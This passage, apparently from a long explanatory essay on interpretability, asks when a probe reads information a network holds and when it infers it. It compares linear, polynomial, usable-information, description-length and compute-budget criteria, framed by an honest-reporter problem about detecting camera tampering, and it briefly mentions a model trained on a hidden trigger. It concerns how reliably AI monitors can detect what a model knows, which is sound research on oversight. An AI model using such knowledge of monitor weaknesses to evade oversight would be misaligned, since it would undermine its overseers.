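Another option is to restrict what the map must achieve rather than what form it takes. Replying to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that this explains little unless the match also holds for new inputs, because people want explanations that predict what a system will do next. They cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variations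 of a task. They think this may partly justify linear maps, but expect the right restriction to depend on the system and the task.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports requiring readouts to generalize. When they tested the maps on texts with names that hadn't appeared in training, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised Pythia model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps were still perfect, and linear ones did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore separated the trained model from the random one without requiring the maps to be linear.

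However, this requirement only excludes maps that memorise. A reporter that can break a cipher will work on new messages, just as a probe that can multiply will work on new equations. With enough capacity and training data, a map might learn to compare names in general, and it could then pass the test even on a random network.

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose a network's first activation is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the later layers ignore it. The second activation controls the verb, which is singular below zero and plural above it. "The man next to the counter" produces (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" produces (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb. The map from the addition example converts the man's activations into a sum of −1.5 and a difference of −0.5, and the woman's into a sum of 0.5 and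 a difference of 1.5. Copying the woman's sum to the man's sentence gives a sum of 0.5 and a difference of −0.5, which convert back to (0, 0.5) and make the verb plural. The swap makes it look as if the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the verb changed because the map combines two unrelated directions.

Sutter and colleagues found such a false match for gender and verbs in a Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found one for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, where the hypothesis was plausible. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. When they removed both directions from the layer, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for what researchers remove, but this model's addition apparently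 didn't depend much on the "carry" identified with the linear map.

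## Where else could the line between reading and inferring be drawn?

A readout needs some limit, but neither the encrypted message nor the theorem about algorithms shows that the limit should be linearity. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several others. Four familiar cases show how these limits differ.

- A layer stores three clues to tampering, and the network never combines them.
- A fact is true when two yes/no variables are equal, and a layer stores the variables but not whether they match.
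- A layer stores the day of the week only as a point on a circle, and the question is whether it is Monday, Wednesday or Friday.
- A network has random weights, yet a probe on its activations can tell nouns from verbs.

Ideally, the clues and the untrained network would count as inferring, because the network hasn't computed the answers and the probe learns them from the labels. The circle should count as reading, at least in models that calculate with it. The two variables matter because the honest reporter may have to compare them, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of the 38th and 187th variables.

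### What the next layer could read

A common defence of linear probes is based on what the network's next layer can compute. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that a typical layer applies a linear function and then a nonlinearity. If one layer stores a feature as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can select it with its weights and respond to it consistently. If the layer stores the feature nonlinearly, the network needs several layers to retrieve it, which Elhage and colleagues expect to be inefficient.

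On this view, a probe is reading rather than inferring if it does no more than the network's next step could do. This explains why linearity in particular should matter, which the weakness of linear probes doesn't explain. But it isn't clear what counts as one step. A single neuron can't compute whether two variables are equal, but two neurons can if their outputs are added together. A transformer layer adds up its neurons' outputs before writing the result into the activations, so a whole layer can make the comparison. If one step is a whole layer, an MLP probe with one hidden layer is as legitimate as a linear probe.

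The standard could also be stricter than a linear probe. Hänni and colleagues point out that the network may not be able to use a feature in later computation if a threshold merely separates its presence from its absence, even though a linear probe can read such a feature perfectly.

Attention complicates matters further, because it lets the network compare two tokens. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the component whose access it is meant to measure. For a final layer that consists of a linear map and a softmax, this gives a linear probe. For an attention head, it gives a probe that scores each pair of words by

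(K hᵢ)·(Q hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' activations and K and Q are trained matrices.

Pimentel and colleagues trained such probes to recover the tree of grammatical dependencies in a sentence. They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, three language models of similar design. When the researchers forced K and Q to be equal, as in earlier probes for syntactic distance, the best result was only 23 bits. The probe did not score as high on an untrained network, so for this task the boundary separated trained networks from untrained ones fairly well.

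These figures describe what an attention head could extract, which may be much more than any head actually extracts. When the researchers replaced the trained probe with BERT's own attention weights, no head produced anything closely resembling a syntax tree. Several heads may each extract part of a tree, or the model may not use the trees for its attention.

A more ambitious argument holds that the network's design forces it to store features linearly. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) start from the fact that attention heads copy information through linear maps and the final layer is linear. They prove that any "communicable" feature must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. However, their definition of "communicable" already requires that a linear map can recover the feature, so the theorem adds little to that assumption. A linear map can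 also pass on information that no linear probe can read. For example, an attention head that copies two variables to another token also copies everything the next layer needs to work out whether they are equal.

Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its final linear layer. The network got about 95% of validation examples right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So the form in which a network stores an answer seems to depend partly on the component that will read it. Language models normally end in a linear layer, which is a good reason to expect the next token to be linearly readable just before the output, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a fact the model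 never outputs.

### Probes that do not depend on the coordinates

Two networks can behave identically and still have different activations. For example, doubling one activation and halving every weight applied to it leaves the outputs unchanged. A probe family that works in one of these networks and fails in the other would be measuring the coordinates rather than the information. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* bases a boundary between reading and inferring on this idea.

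The paper proves that if two networks ending in a linear map always give the same output scores, then under mild conditions their final activations differ only by an affine change, which is an invertible linear map plus a shift. It then looks for probe families that are stable under all affine changes and simple, meaning that every probe in the family is a weighted sum of functions from the same finite list. The only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, quadratic probes add products of two activations, cubic probes add products of three, and so on.

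The choice of coordinates can matter a lot for other families of probes. In one test, a quadratic probe could use only the 50 products that had been most useful in the original coordinates. After random affine changes of coordinates, its R² was −18.3, far worse than always guessing the average. The full quadratic probe performed almost the same after the changes.

The theorem doesn't determine the degree, which matters a lot for the circle of days. A polynomial of degree N can switch between yes and no at most 2N times around a circle. If a layer contains only the circle, a linear probe can fit 44 of the 128 ways to label the seven days, and a quadratic probe can fit 114. The other 14, including the one that picks out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, require a cubic probe. In a similar test in the paper, with labels that alternate around a circle, probes of degree N − 1 were at chance for every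 N from 2 to 8, while those of degree N were almost perfect.

Independence from coordinates also probably isn't what rules out other probes. MLP probes with ten hidden neurons don't depend on the coordinates either, because their first layer can undo any affine change. They fail only the simplicity condition, since adding two together may produce a probe that needs 20 hidden neurons. That condition is reasonable, but it amounts to requiring that probes be weak. The proof of the symmetry also covers only the final layer. The paper acknowledges that middle layers, where truth probes often work best, may have different symmetries and allow richer probes.

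The paper demonstrates quadratic probes mainly by testing whether they can detect that a verb agrees in number with a subject. The researchers trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then trained a second probe on these scores. A linear second probe reached an AUROC of 0.733 in the smallest of three Pythia models and 0.755 in the largest. A rank-one quadratic probe, which multiplies two weighted sums of the scores, reached 0.901 and 0.955. The gain across the three models was 16.8 to 20.0 points.

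This is a clear case of probe-side inference. To stop the probe from recognising individual sentences, the researchers always took the subject and the verb from different sentences. The model never processed the two words together, so it can't have computed whether they agreed, and the probe made the whole comparison. The probe also depended heavily on the labelled properties in the first stage, since probes trained directly on the raw activations scored 20 to 32 points lower. A quadratic probe can read whether two variables are equal when an honest reporter needs that, but it can just as easily compare two facts that the network never compared.

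### Usable information

Mutual information has no limit on the reader's computing power, which is why it credits an encrypted message with the whole plan. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, add the limit to the definition. For a fact T, activations R and a family of permitted probes V, the usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

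H_V(T | R) is the lowest average penalty for any probe in V, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct answer. H_V(T) is the lowest average penalty for probes in V that ignore the activations. Usable information is the difference, H_V(T) − H_V(T | R). If V contains every function, this difference is mutual information. If V contains linear predictions of a number with a fixed amount of noise, it is R² multiplied by the number's variance. So the R² of a linear probe already measures usable information.

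Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Suppose a and b are independent yes/no features, each true half the time, and T is whether they are equal. If V contains only linear probes, the best one can do with a and b is to give "equal" a probability of 50% every time. The penalty is 1 bit with or without the activations, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose the next layer adds a neuron that computes a AND b. The weighted sum

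1 − a − b + 2·(a AND b)

is 1 when the features are equal and 0 when they aren't, so a linear probe can now answer with near certainty. The usable information has risen to 1 bit, although the mutual information was 1 bit all along.

Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which greatly increases the information that a reader of ordinary language can use. Measuring usable information would therefore distinguish a predictor that had decrypted the robber's message from one that had only seen it. Usable information is also easier to estimate. For linear probes with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that halves each time the number of examples quadruples.

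The formula doesn't say what V should be, so it makes the question about the boundary more precise without answering it. It also measures only what a probe can predict, and the three clues give a linear probe plenty of usable information about tampering whether or not anything in the network combines them.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a related quantity that deals with part of this problem. Conditional usable information counts only what the activations add to some other variable. If that variable were the activations of an untrained copy of the network, the measure would count only what training had contributed. The clues would still get full credit, because the network learned to detect each of them.

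### The length of the description

Another approach counts the probe's own complexity as part of the result. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible and can use a probe to compress them. The correct label takes 0.15 bits to send if the probe gives it a probability of 90%, and 6.6 bits if the probe gives it 1%. The receiver needs the same probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to describe it.

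Voita and Titov measured this description length in two ways. In the variational version, the sender transmits the probe's weights, and weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits. In the online version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and the sender and receiver train identical probes on them. The sender then uses the probe to compress the next batch, and both sides retrain after every batch. A probe that learns from few examples saves bits on the early batches. The two versions gave similar results.

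They applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, using an MLP probe on ELMo. The lengths below are in thousands of bits and are for the variational version.

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
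| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed a much longer description for the random tags. Description length was also more consistent than accuracy when the researchers varied the probe. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight cases, while the description was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

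Description length is less decisive about untrained networks. It correctly shows that training helped, but random layers also reduce it substantially. In a larger part-of-speech experiment, encoding the labels took 483,000 bits with ELMo's word vectors and 209,000 with its trained first layer. When Voita and Titov replaced everything above the word vectors with random weights, it took 273,000 bits, so the random layers provided about three-quarters of the reduction. They provided about half for labelling phrases, a task that depends more on context.

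Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Pareto Probing*. A description length depends on which probes the sender and receiver agree in advance to treat as simple, and researchers could make that choice to favour whichever probes they like. Always preferring the simplest probe would not avoid the problem. On common grammatical tasks, very simple probes do best when given a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the current word and 0 for all others. By that standard, a vector that only identifies the current word contains more grammar than BERT, which Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical.

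"Pareto Probing" recommends plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity and comparing whole curves. In its experiments, BERT's advantage over vectors that ignore context was small when the probe labelled single words or links, and large when it had to recover the full dependency tree.

Neither a short description nor a good position on the curve shows that the network reached the answer. A probe needs only three weights and a constant to combine the clues about tampering, so its description is about as short as a probe's can be.

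### A share of the predictor's computation

If the concern is that the probe does computation that should be the network's, it seems natural to limit the probe to a small fraction of the network's computation. The architectural principle of Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues is a strict version, since it allows the probe a single network component. A looser version might allow 1% of the network's computation.

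A budget of 1% of the model's computation would allow far more than a linear probe uses. Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, performs roughly 26 billion operations for each token. A linear probe on one of its layers performs about 10,000, less than one in two million. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden neurons performs about 10 million, or 0.04% of the model's total. A 1% budget would allow about 25,000 hidden neurons, which is ample for comparing variables, reading the days from a circle and doing simple arithmetic.

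Such a budget rules out breaking ciphers and factoring large numbers, but many inferences that matter in the vault take little computation. The budget also becomes less restrictive as the predictor grows. The computation the human simulator needs doesn't grow with the predictor, so 1% of a big enough predictor's computation would be enough to run the simulator.

It would make more sense to set the probe's computation budget separately for each question, so that the probe is allowed only a small part of the work needed to answer from the raw input. This is the idea behind Järviniemi's argument about factoring. But for most questions, nobody knows the minimum work needed to answer from the raw input.

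The three clues are a problem for this version too. Detecting a covered lens or skipped timestamps from raw footage takes far more computation than adding three numbers, so the network has done nearly all the work of detecting the tampering without reaching the conclusion. The amount of work a network has done therefore doesn't determine whether it has the answer.

### Explicit and implicit

Philosophers had a similar debate about minds and computer programs. A person who knows the rules of arithmetic has, in some sense, all the information needed to multiply 17 by 23, but that is different from knowing that the answer is 391. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) argued that information is explicit if the system can access it immediately. His test was whether access takes constant time, meaning that the time doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

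The smallest number in a sorted list is explicit because it always comes first. In an unsorted list it is only implicit, because finding it takes longer as the list grows. Access time also distinguishes two of the nonlinear codes that linear probes struggle with. Reading the ninth symbol from an onion representation requires removing the eight before it, so later symbols take longer to read. Reading the day from a circle takes the same two weighted sums for any day.

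Constant time doesn't favour linear probes, however, because any probe of fixed size, linear or not, performs the same number of operations on every input. The test also leaves open who has access to the information. Steiner, in *Mental Explicitness*, distinguishes representations in a system from representations for the system. The visual system, for example, processes much information that a person can never know explicitly. A probe shows that its designers have easy access to information, but it doesn't show that the network does.

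Neuroscientists often take successful decoding of brain activity as strong evidence of what the activity represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum. They argue that it is false and that decodability is a poor guide to the content of neural representations.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which the researchers successfully decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, though the two systems represent numbers differently. Decoding requires only a systematic relation between them. Linear probes have the same weakness. The binary digits of 13 are 1101, and a probe with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 would return 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13. It would be right about every four-digit binary number, even if the system only ever used the digits separately.

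Neuroscientists also disagree about whether linear maps are the right limit. Geiger and colleagues cite Ivanova and colleagues (2022) for the suggestion that linear maps may be needlessly restrictive, and Thobani and colleagues (2025) for the suggestion that arbitrary linear maps are too permissive. Both may be right, since a linear probe can't check whether two variables are equal but can combine clues that the network keeps separate.

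Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. Probing tests the first condition and interventions test the second. For evidence on the third, one could compare the probe's mistakes with the network's.

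Suppose a power cut makes the timestamps skip and a spider covers the lens. A probe that adds up these clues would wrongly report tampering. If the predictor had itself inferred tampering, its forecasts should contain a matching mistake, such as frozen footage when the real footage continues normally. If its forecasts remain accurate, the error probably arose in the probe. This comparison needs enough cases where people know the truth, and it is only suggestive, because a predictor could make a wrong inference that does not affect its forecast.

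### The four cases compared

The table shows how each boundary would classify the four cases. The row for usable information assumes that V contains only linear probes, and the last row applies the condition that the network must use the answer.

| Boundary | Three clues | Two variables | Circle of days | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Reading | Inferring | Inferring | Reading |
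| One step by a whole layer | Reading | Reading | Reading | Reading |
| Polynomial probe | Reading | Reading from degree 2 | Reading from degree 3 | Reading |
| Usable information | High | None | Low | High, but lower than after training |
| Description length | Short | Short | Short | Longer than after training |
| 1% of the network's computation | Reading | Reading | Reading | Reading |
| Constant access time | Reading | Reading | Reading | Reading |
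| Use by the network | Inferring | Depends on whether it compares them | Reading in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Inferring |

The untrained network's results are for parts of speech, and they can differ for harder questions. On full syntax trees, the attention probe did separate trained networks from an untrained one.

No limit on complexity can admit the honest reporter that compares two variables and exclude the probe that infers tampering from the three clues. Combining the clues takes one weighted sum, and comparing the variables takes more than that. As the first two columns show, every probe family in the table that can make the comparison can also combine the clues. Moving the limit beyond linear probes admits both more honest readouts and more inferences, as the agreement experiment showed.

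The clues count as inferring only in the row about use, which concerns the network and not the probe. That criterion can't replace a limit on the readout, because a test of use also requires a restricted map.

### A difference of kind or of degree?

Most of these proposals describe differences of degree. Usable information and description length are continuous, and polynomial degree rises one step at a time. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the description lengths of 483,000, 273,000 and 209,000 bits lie on one scale, which has no point where inferring stops and reading starts. A linear probe is a convenient point on such scales because training one is easy and reliable, and because single neurons work in a similar way.

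Use can also be a matter of degree, although whether a network's behaviour depends on a conclusion looks more like a yes-or-no question. A network may rely on a fact for some outputs but not others. After Järviniemi trained his model to stop acting on the trigger, the model may have kept only fragments of the calculation, in which case it would be hard to say whether it had the answer.

There are therefore two scales: how easy it is to get the answer from the activations, and how much the network's behaviour depends on that answer. A fact can be high on one and low on the other. Drawing the conclusion from the three clues takes almost no work, but the network doesn't use that conclusion. The symbols in the onion code are much harder to extract, and the network can't do its task without them.
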